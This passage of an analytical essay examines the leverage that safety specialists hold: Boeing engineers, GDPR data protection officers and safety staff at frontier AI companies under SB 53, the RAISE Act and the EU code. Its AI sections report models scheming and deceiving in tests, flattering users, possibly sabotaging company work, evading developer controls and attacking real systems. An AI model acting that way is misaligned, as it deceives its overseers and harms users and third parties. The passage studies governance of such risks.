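
Boeing had changed the engineers' reporting lines more than the control of their pay. An engineer with a sympathetic supervisor may still hesitate to delay an aircraft if the company waiting for it sets the engineer's salary.

A dispute that became public two months later shows how this can happen without an obvious punishment. According to SPEEA (2024), the union that represents Boeing's engineers, two of its members in the unit held firm under heavy pressure from the company and then received performance reviews that damaged their careers. The union filed a labour complaint to make Boeing give the FAA a report on the matter. This is the union's account, and it leaves open whether the reviews formally amounted to retaliation. If the complaint is accurate, the FAA had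 not seen the report about the treatment of two engineers who were doing its work.

Broderick's *Survey Flags Concerns Within Boeing's FAA Designees* describes an independent survey, supported by Boeing, in which many members of the unit felt less pressure than in the past, though nearly 25 per cent still feared retaliation for raising safety concerns. This figure can't be compared directly with the earlier 35 per cent, because fearing retaliation is different from reporting a conflict of interest. If the respondents were typical of the unit, hundreds of people may still have been afraid to do part of their job.

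None of these surveys measures whether engineers approved something they should have refused. The January 2024 door panel blowout on an Alaska Airlines flight is little evidence either way about pressure on the people who approve designs, because investigators said in a preliminary report that bolts were missing after a repair at Boeing's factory.

### Data protection officers in Europe

European law deals directly with the fear of dismissal. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer. By 2023 more than 700,000 had registered one. Three of its articles define the post:

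- **Article 37** says who needs an officer. The duty covers public bodies other than courts, and companies whose core business involves regularly monitoring people on a large scale or handling large amounts of sensitive data, such as health records.
- **Article 38** sets the officer's position. The organisation must involve the officer in good time in every issue that concerns personal data, provide enough resources, and give no instructions about how to do the job. It may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing it. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.
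- **Article 39** lists the tasks, which include advising the organisation, monitoring whether it obeys the law and cooperating with the public authority that enforces it.

The officer can therefore take concerns directly to the organisation's top management or to the regulator. The GDPR also sets substantive standards, so an officer can sometimes tell a manager that a plan is illegal as well as harmful.

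The protection against dismissal covers only officers dismissed for doing their job, so a company that wants to remove an awkward officer may call the dismissal a restructuring. German law narrows this gap by requiring good cause for any dismissal of an officer whom the company was obliged to appoint.

In *Leistritz* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided whether Germany could give data protection officers more protection from dismissal than the GDPR does. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 22 June 2022, C-534/20, Leistritz* explains that German law, but not the GDPR, required the company to have an officer, and that the company had dismissed its officer with ordinary notice. The court held that a country may give officers this extra protection as long as it does not undermine the aims of the GDPR. According to the law firm Wiggin, the court said a rule would go too far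 if, for example, it stopped a company from dismissing an officer who was no longer qualified or no longer did the work properly. A German officer may therefore be much safer from dismissal than one in a country that offers only the GDPR's basic protection.

In the *X-FAB Dresden* case, JD Supra reports, the court said that a data protection officer can't also decide why and how the organisation processes personal data, because the officer has to review those decisions independently. The officer can join a project early but can only give advice, unlike the New Guard, who ran the Orme study themselves.

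Evidence on how this works in practice comes mainly from regulators. In 2023, 25 data protection authorities investigated the position of data protection officers. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the authorities, combined their findings in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024). The authorities contacted 61,962 organisations and officers and received 17,490 completed questionnaires. They reported that some officers had too few staff, some had conflicting duties, and some did not report to top management as the law requires.

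The answers probably make the situation look better than it was. Organisations completed 15,108 of the questionnaires, while officers completed only 2,382. Authorities that asked questions in a formal investigation also tended to get more favourable answers about compliance than those that ran large anonymous surveys, so some respondents may have overstated compliance to the regulator. Only twelve organisations admitted failing to appoint a required officer, and the EDPB thought it highly unlikely that this was the true number.

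The survey also allows a rare comparison between public and private employers with the same legal duty, because four authorities questioned only private organisations and six questioned mainly public ones.

| Position of the officer | Private | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Has sufficient resources | 91% | 66% |
| Has a deputy | 56.3% | 36.4% |
| Has a budget | 56.8% | 26.6% |
| Manages the budget, where there is one | 53.4% | 36.3% |

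Companies did better on every measure, but the two groups came from different countries, and one of the four private surveys covered only financial firms, which are used to regulation. The comparison is fairer in Belgium, where the authority contacted officers in both sectors. There, 61.3 per cent of public-sector respondents said they had insufficient resources, compared with 33.3 per cent in the private sector. This counts against the assumption that a specialist is always worse off in a company. Companies that fear a fine may find the money for a deputy more easily than a town council can.

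Resources do not guarantee influence. The questionnaire covered budgets, training and working hours, but not whether an officer had ever persuaded anyone to change or abandon a product. An officer with a large budget may spend it on paperwork, and one without a deputy may still stop a bad project by talking to the chief executive. The authorities saw enough risk of interference to recommend that officers be able to collect evidence of it. An officer would need that evidence if the company later dismissed them and gave some other reason.

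## What AI assessment duties give to safety staff

Three recent laws require frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to assess whether their models could cause a disaster. Safety staff at these companies assess or reduce the models' risks, much as a Forest Service biologist assesses a timber sale. In Taylor's account, such people need official positions, a role in the decision, a written record and an outsider who can act on that record. In a private company they also need protection from dismissal, which federal biologists mostly had.

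### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect at the start of 2026. Its text, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) by AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and then follow it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to one incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also take one of a few forms, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

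New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature, and signed those amendments in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments bring the act into line with California's SB 53. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, California's wording replaced much of the original text, but several of New York's own provisions remain.

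The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning severe risks from the most advanced capabilities. Companies can comply by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part of the code, with a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. The act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date the European Commission starts enforcing them.

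| | NEPA | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1970 | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 (enforcement a year later) |
| Posts and resources | Several disciplines, no named posts | Company describes its own governance | Largely follows California | Senior risk post outside research and product; staff, money, computing power |
| Place in the decision | Statement before approval | Review is part of the release decision | Largely follows California | Lighter tests during development, full assessment before release |
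| Written record | Public statement and administrative record | Public summaries, with redactions | Public framework and disclosures | Detailed report to the regulator |
| Who can enforce | Outside litigants | Attorney General | Department of Financial Services | European Commission |
| Main sanction | Court can stop the project | Up to $1m per violation | Up to $1m per violation | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher; recall |
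| Employee protection | Civil service and whistleblower laws | Special protection for risk staff | General state whistleblower law | Code's terms on retaliation; EU whistleblower directive |

### Posts, money and computing power

SB 53 doesn't require a developer to hire anyone. The framework it requires must describe "internal governance practices", and a company could satisfy that with a small committee. NEPA did not say whom to hire either, but a dam-building agency had few people who knew enough about trout to assess the effects on them. An AI developer already employs engineers who know how to test models, so it can give them the assessment without bringing in anyone with different values. The Soil Conservation Service at first relied on its existing staff in much the same way.

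The code is far more specific. In the version published by the European Commission (2025), a company counts as having met the commitment on responsibilities if it divides them as follows. The executives who run research or products are responsible for the risks their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work on those risks, including the assessments, and cannot also run research or products. A board committee or independent body oversees them all, and somebody else, such as the head of internal audit, checks that the system works.

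Signatories also promise appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters because testing a model means running it many times on expensive chips that other teams want for training the next one. Each company has to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report describing the resources the company gave its internal evaluators, so the regulator can notice if the safety team had too little computing power.

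This is a better start than most environmental specialists had. But American banks are a discouraging precedent, since the law that forced them to create risk committees and risk officers had no clear effect on how much risk they took. A risk executive who is kept out of research may also hear about plans late, a problem Shapiro's analysts described.

### When the assessment happens

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover how the developer reviews its assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A model used internally could cause harm before any customer sees it, for instance by evading the controls on its developer's computers. Large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of the risk from internal use, normally every three months.

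The public report on a new model may come out on the same day as the model. Outsiders therefore have no draft to comment on, and a safety researcher who is losing an argument in the week before release can't point to any public objections. The researcher has to rely on colleagues' support or persuade managers that the published summary will look bad.

Signatories to the European code start earlier, with lighter tests at set points during development, defined for example by the amount of computing power used in training. They then run a full assessment before putting the model on the market. If the risks are unacceptable, the company has to reduce them and assess the model again. The early tests are probably the most useful part for safety staff, because changing a training plan halfway through costs less than withdrawing a finished product. But the company chooses the testing points and writes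 the criteria for an acceptable risk.

Even the AI Office may not see the full reasoning until after the release. It normally receives the report by release day, but it can give a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if the company sends a shorter interim version.

### What goes into the record

A company's European report must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update the report. A specialist who gets a precise condition into the first version, such as a score on a test of hacking ability, can therefore use it months later to call for an update. The report must also contain all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples from each evaluation, which makes it harder for the company to show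 the regulator only reassuring results.

The company must explain how it decided to go ahead, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The code's list of contents does not mention objections from the company's own staff, so an AI company can send a complete report to Brussels without revealing that half its safety team disagreed. In the owl litigation, by contrast, O'Halloran's internal memo helped the plaintiffs because Judge Dwyer could read it.

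In California, the public gets summaries of the assessments and their results. A company may redact what it needs to in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted material for five years.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. This gives a written objection some of the force it has under NEPA. If a manager announces that a model passed a test after reading a staff memo reporting that it failed, the manager will find it harder to claim good faith. But the memo can only have this effect if it reaches the Attorney General, and an objection that the risk is too high would not make an accurate summary misleading.

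### The missing litigant

Only California's Attorney General can sue for SB 53's penalties, so environmental groups, customers and rival companies can't, however bad the assessment. In New York, the Department of Financial Services has that role and can also write rules under the RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts New York's maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, the same as California's.

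These penalties are tiny for the companies concerned. Suppose a specialist wants to postpone a model for two weeks, which would cost $50 million in lost sales. A manager who weighed that loss only against a single $1 million penalty would refuse, even if the company were certain to be sued and lose. The smallest company in California's top tier takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. Repeated violations would cost more, and the publicity might hurt more than the fine, but the state penalties alone give safety staff very little leverage.

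The European fine is large enough to affect whether a company heeds its specialist. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, 3 per cent is $600 million. If the chance of enforcement were 30 per cent, and ignoring the specialist raised the chance of losing by 30 percentage points, the expected cost of ignoring the specialist would be $54 million, slightly more than the cost of the delay. These numbers are invented, and the chance of enforcement depends on the AI Office having the staff to find a weak assessment and the will to act on it. The safety chapter's drafters urged the Commission to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 people. They expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under the rules, so a unit of that size could examine each one closely.

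A regulator can read confidential material that campaign groups would not see. But if the regulator decides not to act, nobody else can bring the case, whereas opponents of a timber sale can sue without an official's permission.

State enforcement is also under political pressure. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, but a court could strike one down, and Congress could override it. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. A federal statute that replaced the state laws could therefore remove both the protection for California's safety staff and the duty to publish assessments, unless it included similar provisions.

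It is too early to judge enforcement from official figures. New York's law has not taken effect, and California's first annual summaries of incident reports and employees' reports are due from January 2027.

### Injured people and investors

Somebody hurt by an AI model may be able to sue the developer under ordinary liability law. Selbst (2021), in *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, explains that an assessment duty could produce evidence for such a suit. If an employer's hiring software discriminates, a court may need to know which alternatives the developer tested and why it rejected them. Without an assessment duty, the developer has little reason to test alternatives or record why it rejected them. California's five-year retention rule could also preserve evidence for injured people, since a court might order a company to hand over what it had removed from its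 public report.

However, these lawsuits come after the harm. That may be tolerable for a biased hiring tool, where later applicants benefit from the first applicant's case. Suing afterwards is a poor substitute for a NEPA lawsuit when the danger is an engineered epidemic, and a company might not have enough money to pay for the damage.

Investors can act earlier. A disaster could wipe out the value of their shares, and they can sue over misleading statements in a company's securities filings. But investors also care about the customers a company may lose by releasing its models late. Selbst cites interviews with people responsible for ethics at technology companies, who felt strong pressure from investors to treat ethics as a way of avoiding losses and to adopt only practices that did not hurt profits. A safety researcher can appeal to investors' fear of a scandal or a ruinous accident,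 but investors will help less with a risk that falls mainly on other people.

### What an outside evaluator can see

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, comes closest to being an informed outsider. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025,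 but would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

An environmental group challenging a dam usually works only from documents, whereas METR could also question the people who wrote them. In return, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from what METR published, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and state which of them depended on missing evidence. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it.

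Anthropic's reason is serious, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing the methods behind it could increase the danger. Congress didn't face this problem when it passed NEPA, since describing a threatened trout stream doesn't help anyone build a dam.

METR also checked what Anthropic had told the public in August. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public report had said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, where the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely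 to be too high than too low, but added that an overall speedup above two seemed plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

The public sentence matched the central estimate, so it was not false, but it did not show how close the number was or how unsure the company was about it. Whoever wrote the private version had recorded that doubt, and an outsider who read both could point out the difference. At the Alaska leasing office, only leaked emails and a federal audit revealed similar differences between drafts.

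In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work, and found the evidence generally clearly presented. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and poorly framed questions. This record counts against Selbst's warning that private assessors will depend on the industry for money and so need a reputation for being friendly to it.

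METR depends on companies for access, however. It says on its home page that it has partnered in the past with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic, and that these companies have provided access and free use of models. Any of them could decline to invite METR back. SB 53 would not prevent this, because a developer only has to describe its approach to outside assessment and report how far outsiders took part. The European code makes refusal more awkward, because signatories have to justify going without independent evaluators.

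An evaluator such as METR can't stop a release or obtain an injunction, but its criticism gives safety staff something to cite in the next argument and might prompt a regulator to investigate. Similarly, commentators on impact statements in the 1970s often won by persuading another official body to act.

### Protection for employees

SB 53 gives special protection to internal safety specialists. It defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Critical safety incidents include theft of a model that leads to injury, loss of control that causes death, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A researcher who tests for these dangers is clearly covered. The definition may not cover an engineer who trains the model and happens to notice a problem, or a specialist in harms such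 as discrimination. Those employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place.

A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's assessment and reporting rules. Nor may it use a contract to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists, and may report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager above the employee, or a covered colleague with power to investigate.

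Journalists, campaign groups and evaluators such as METR are not on that list. Jeff DeBonis gave his suppressed comments on a timber sale to a local conservation group, and an AI safety researcher who did the same would not have this protection. Employees' reports to the state are also exempt from California's public records law, so outside groups cannot use that law to obtain them. The act therefore protects an alliance between insiders and officials, but not the alliance with outside groups that much of Taylor's account depends on.

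Once an employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. Employers of federal whistleblowers had a much easier defence in the 1980s. A judge can order a temporary halt to the retaliation, and an appeal does not suspend that order. In deciding whether to grant it, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees. The judge can also make the company pay a successful employee's legal fees.

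Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give each person who reports a concern monthly updates and share the reports with directors and senior officers every quarter, excluding anyone a report accuses. Luskin (2025) argues that the law falls short on whistleblower protection but still calls its secure channel and workplace notices a step forward. The quarterly rule may matter more to safety staff than the right to sue, because it gets a warning past the product manager to the board before anyone has lost their job.

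New York's general whistleblower law protects workers who tell a supervisor or public body about illegal conduct, or about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Workers don't need to have a safety job to be protected.

The European code lists forms of retaliation in more detail, including demotion, legal action, a hostile workplace and negative evaluations. Two of the Boeing engineers who approved designs for the aviation regulator complained of being punished with negative evaluations. But the code presents the absence of retaliation as an example of an indicator of a "healthy risk culture", alongside staff surveys and clear messages from leaders, which is weaker than a rule an employee could enforce in court. The example also covers only retaliation for giving information to the authorities. The chapter's drafters thought existing legal protection had gaps and asked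 the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, which it did in November 2025.

### Selbst's forecast

Selbst, a law professor, wrote before any of these laws existed, mainly about software that makes decisions on jobs, loans and medical care. He saw two purposes in making companies assess such systems. The first is to make developers think about harm before a design becomes too hard to change, and the second is to create records that help governments write better rules later. He expected companies to frustrate the first purpose but thought the second could be achieved.

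Selbst argues that because only the developer knows enough to carry out the assessment, the law has to leave it room for judgement. Compliance staff then translate the duty into terms that managers already use, such as legal exposure and reputation. The company sets up committees and checklists, and judges and regulators come to accept these as proof of compliance, whether or not they reduce the harm. Selbst takes much of this from the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research on how American employers responded to discrimination law. He allows that committed specialists with sympathetic managers can make such structures work.

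SB 53 is open to this criticism. A large developer writes its own framework, chooses its own danger thresholds and pays a penalty if it breaks its own rules. Promising to stop at a particular test score creates a legal risk that a company can almost entirely avoid by promising only to consider the results carefully. Vague promises also weaken the employee's position, because it is hard to report a violation of a rule with no definite content. Selbst proposes that the law set some concrete minimum standards and leave the rest flexible. The European code does this for procedures and responsibilities, but it too lets companies define acceptable risk.

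His forecast may be too gloomy for frontier developers in one respect. A catastrophe caused by a model could destroy the company that made it, whereas an employer can use a biased hiring tool for years without suffering. The history of safety frameworks also fits his more hopeful argument that a few leading companies can set norms that others follow. California's legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing these frameworks voluntarily, though not consistently enough. SB 53 made publication compulsory for all large developers, which should help safety staff most in companies whose leaders would otherwise have stopped publishing.

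The second purpose looks more achievable, at least for governments. Selbst thought records could be useful even if companies complied only partly, because regulators can compare what different developers tested and what they overlooked. The AI Office should receive its reports redacted only where national security laws require it, and can ask for more samples of test results. California gets less, but from 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of frontier models and developers.

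The public will learn much less than it did from impact statements. California will publish its information on incidents and employees' reports only in anonymous, combined form. A historian could trace the Forest Service's argument over the owl through successive published plans, and the Seattle Audubon Society could do so in time to sue. Much of the comparable material on AI models will be in confidential files in Brussels and Sacramento, so outsiders can't use it to challenge the next release, though it can help officials write the next law.

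## What safety staff at AI companies have been able to change

The new assessment laws have barely begun to operate, so most evidence on safety staff comes from years when nobody outside a company could enforce an assessment. Researchers have interviewed many employees with titles such as "ethics" or "responsible AI" who worked on discrimination, privacy and similar harms in ordinary products. The evidence on staff who test frontier models for catastrophic risks comes mostly from what companies publish and what employees say when they leave.

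### Ethics staff without a law behind them

Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics at large technology companies or had made it a personal mission. Nearly all gave outside pressure as a main reason their jobs existed. Much of that pressure followed scandals such as the consultancy Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in political campaigns. Bad publicity created these posts, much as lawsuits had helped create posts for biologists. But the new staff had to put outside criticism into terms their companies already used. One said that ethics never made a company money but could save it a lot. Metcalf and colleagues thought the industry might absorb ethics into its older beliefs, including faith in markets and technical fixes.

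*Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI* (Madaio, Stark and colleagues, 2020) describes a checklist for finding unfairness in AI systems, developed with 48 people at 12 technology companies. Fairness work usually depended on a few committed individuals. One participant said that no stage of development called for objections, so anyone who raised one became an "annoying squeaky wheel". Others feared for their careers. Many thought a formal review would let them object without looking like troublemakers. A legal duty to assess impacts could help even if nobody ever sued, because it would make objecting part of somebody's job. But the study did not test the checklist in use, so this benefit is only what participants hoped for, and some expected colleagues to tick the boxes without thinking.

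Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019. Eleven of them did responsible AI work as volunteers on top of their jobs. Most often, organisations acted only when journalists or regulators pushed them. Some staff used this pressure by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. In several cases, the company formed a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models heading for release. These insiders brought about some change without a court's help, but they were unpaid for this work and some risked their careers.

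*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023), which draws on 25 interviews, reports that few people openly opposed ethics staff. However, product managers controlled the time and money, and teams often consulted ethics staff only after training a model. One interviewee had been an intern on a team that had to prove the company would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw anyone prove this. The company reorganised so often that he had three bosses in three months, and staff who relied on personal relationships had to rebuild them each time. Another interviewee quit after realising that he might have to become a whistleblower with no protection.

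Some of the staff avoided words like "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. That approach probably works well for fixing flaws that annoy customers, but less well for preventing harm to people who never use the product.

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. The people who agreed may have been unusually unhappy, or the most frightened may have stayed silent.

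*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published up to August 2025. From about 2023, companies increasingly had specialised posts and regular procedures for work that volunteers had once improvised. Yet more than 120 of the studies, including recent ones, reported that companies gave this work lower priority than developing and releasing AI. Staff had some success getting money and attention for it by citing regulations, including ones that had not yet taken effect. This worked best in companies with established legal departments.

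That finding partly supports Taylor, because the staff gained influence from an outside threat. It may also make Selbst, a co-author of the review, slightly less pessimistic about assessment duties than he was in 2021. But most of the studies rely on employees' accounts of their own influence, and only two included controlled experiments.

### Releases that companies delayed or altered

Frontier developers publish system cards, reports on how they tested a model before releasing it. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes an early version that schemed and deceived so often in tests that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, advised against releasing it. Anthropic thought much of the problem arose because that version readily followed harmful instructions, and said it had largely fixed this before the release. Anthropic also added stricter safeguards to the finished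 model because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make weapons of mass destruction.

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed the release of a model that anyone would be able to download and that the company could not take back once released. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company needed time for more safety tests. Staff trained a version for misuse to see how dangerous an attacker could make the model, and concluded that this version stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. OpenAI released the model in early August. The tests delayed the release by a few weeks, which is more than many ethics staff in the interview studies could get.

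According to OpenAI's own account, some of its expert testers said in April 2025 that an update to its GPT-4o model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the formal tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. The testers were right but had no measurements to support their judgement, a difficulty that Ali and colleagues' interviewees also described. OpenAI said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block future releases, even when other measurements looked good.

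These accounts show that assessments can change a release, but they rarely record who asked for the change or what managers would have preferred. Companies also choose which episodes to describe, so the accounts would probably leave out a safety researcher who lost an argument about a model that later caused no visible trouble.

Some of the largest interruptions to training came in 2026, after models under test attacked real computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Nolan attributes this partly to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers called for ways to slow the automated development of AI. But the incidents alone gave the companies a strong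 reason to pause, and OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

### Teams closed and merged

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work more deeply into the rest of its research, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

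People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received the promised share of computing power. If so, the researchers had no way to enforce the promise. Under the European code, the company would at least have had to report its resources, which would have revealed the shortfall to a regulator.

OpenAI reorganised again in 2026. In July, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke was leaving and that the company was merging safety and research under a new vice president. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI disputed this and said the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

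Merging safety staff into a research division could help them or sideline them, because of the trade-off Shapiro found between getting involved early and being free to object. Safety researchers inside the division may hear about a training run months sooner. But if they object to it, they must persuade an executive who is also responsible for research progress. A company that follows the European code would still need a different executive to monitor its risks.

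### Dismissals, resignations and disclosures

Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned Timnit Gebru, who studied the harms of AI at Google and left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. In 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team. He linked his dismissal to a memo he had sent the board about weak security. OpenAI said that he had leaked information and that his security concerns were not the reason.

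The Army's dispute with Donald Sweeney was just as bitter, but the Army's inspector general could read the files and publish a finding. Nobody has had that role in the disputes at Google and OpenAI, so outsiders have two incompatible accounts of each.

Press coverage has sometimes led companies to change their practices. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting and governance, refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the clause about shares. OpenAI removed it and released former employees from their promises. This complaint was much easier to win than an argument over whether a model was too dangerous to release, because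 it concerned a document that anyone could read and the company gave up little by dropping the clause.

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly in February 2026. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training methods at both companies, left Anthropic and wrote that neither was "acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes. He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger well but believed they had to reach superintelligence first because no rival would be as careful.

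Two senior safety researchers still at Anthropic then publicly agreed with parts of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more worried. Executives at both companies have argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models also seem better at doing what users intend, at least most of the time.

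*AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention to AI risk rose sharply after Coxon's post and that the chief executives of frontier companies called for a slowdown. That is a large response to one resignation, though calling for a slowdown does not commit anyone to changing a particular model.

Speaking out can harm career prospects in other industries too. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that it had done so in 43 to 57 per cent of its cases. Only 13 per cent of the whistleblowers reported anonymously, and they tended to turn to more independent outsiders over time. Such studies can only include people whose disclosures became known, so they provide little evidence about employees who raised a concern privately and got it fixed.

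### Leverage without litigants

An injunction stops a named action until the defendant does something specific, and the specialist whose evidence supported it can keep working. AI safety staff have had several other kinds of leverage, each weaker in some way:

| Source of leverage | How staff can use it | How it differs from a court order |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce skills | Refuse to work on a project | The company can give the work to someone willing |
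| Public resignation | Leave and explain why | It works once, and the critic loses any say in later decisions |
| Equity | Live on the proceeds of shares after quitting | Shares also reward staff for the company's growth |
| Press attention | Embarrass the company | Attention fades, even if nothing has changed |
| Founders' commitments | Hold leaders to their own promises | The company can rewrite the promise |

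A threat to resign is most useful before anyone carries it out. A manager may delay a release to keep a respected researcher, but once the researcher has left, the manager has no such reason to delay unless others might leave too. By contrast, an agency still has a reason to comply after a court issues an injunction, because complying lets the project resume.

Employees with scarce skills have power when many of them act together. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) describes how Google employees pressed the company in 2018 to withdraw from Project Maven, a Defense Department AI project. But this power belongs to employees in general, and safety staff are a minority of them. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened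 to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him, and he returned within days. The employees had defeated the board responsible for overseeing him. Many also had money at stake, because the company was arranging a sale of employees' shares.

Forest Service biologists owned no share of the timber sales they assessed, but safety staff at AI companies can hold equity in their employers, which can make them both freer and more cautious. Someone who has already sold shares can afford to resign, but someone whose shares will soon be worth far more has a reason to wait. The sums were unusually large in 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that Nolan reported could approach $2 trillion. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that employees may keep quiet when a release or a rising company value rewards everybody.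 It suggests anonymous surveys, private interviews and bonuses for compliance.

Founders' commitments are probably the most useful of these in daily arguments, because a researcher can quote the company's own policy to a manager without threatening anyone. One participant told Madaio and colleagues that it was "magic" when a chief technology officer told staff to think about ethics. But leaders can also withdraw their commitments. Anthropic has removed a pledge to halt the development of its models if it could not control their risks, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Before then, a researcher who thought the risks were out of control could have asked the company to honor the pledge.

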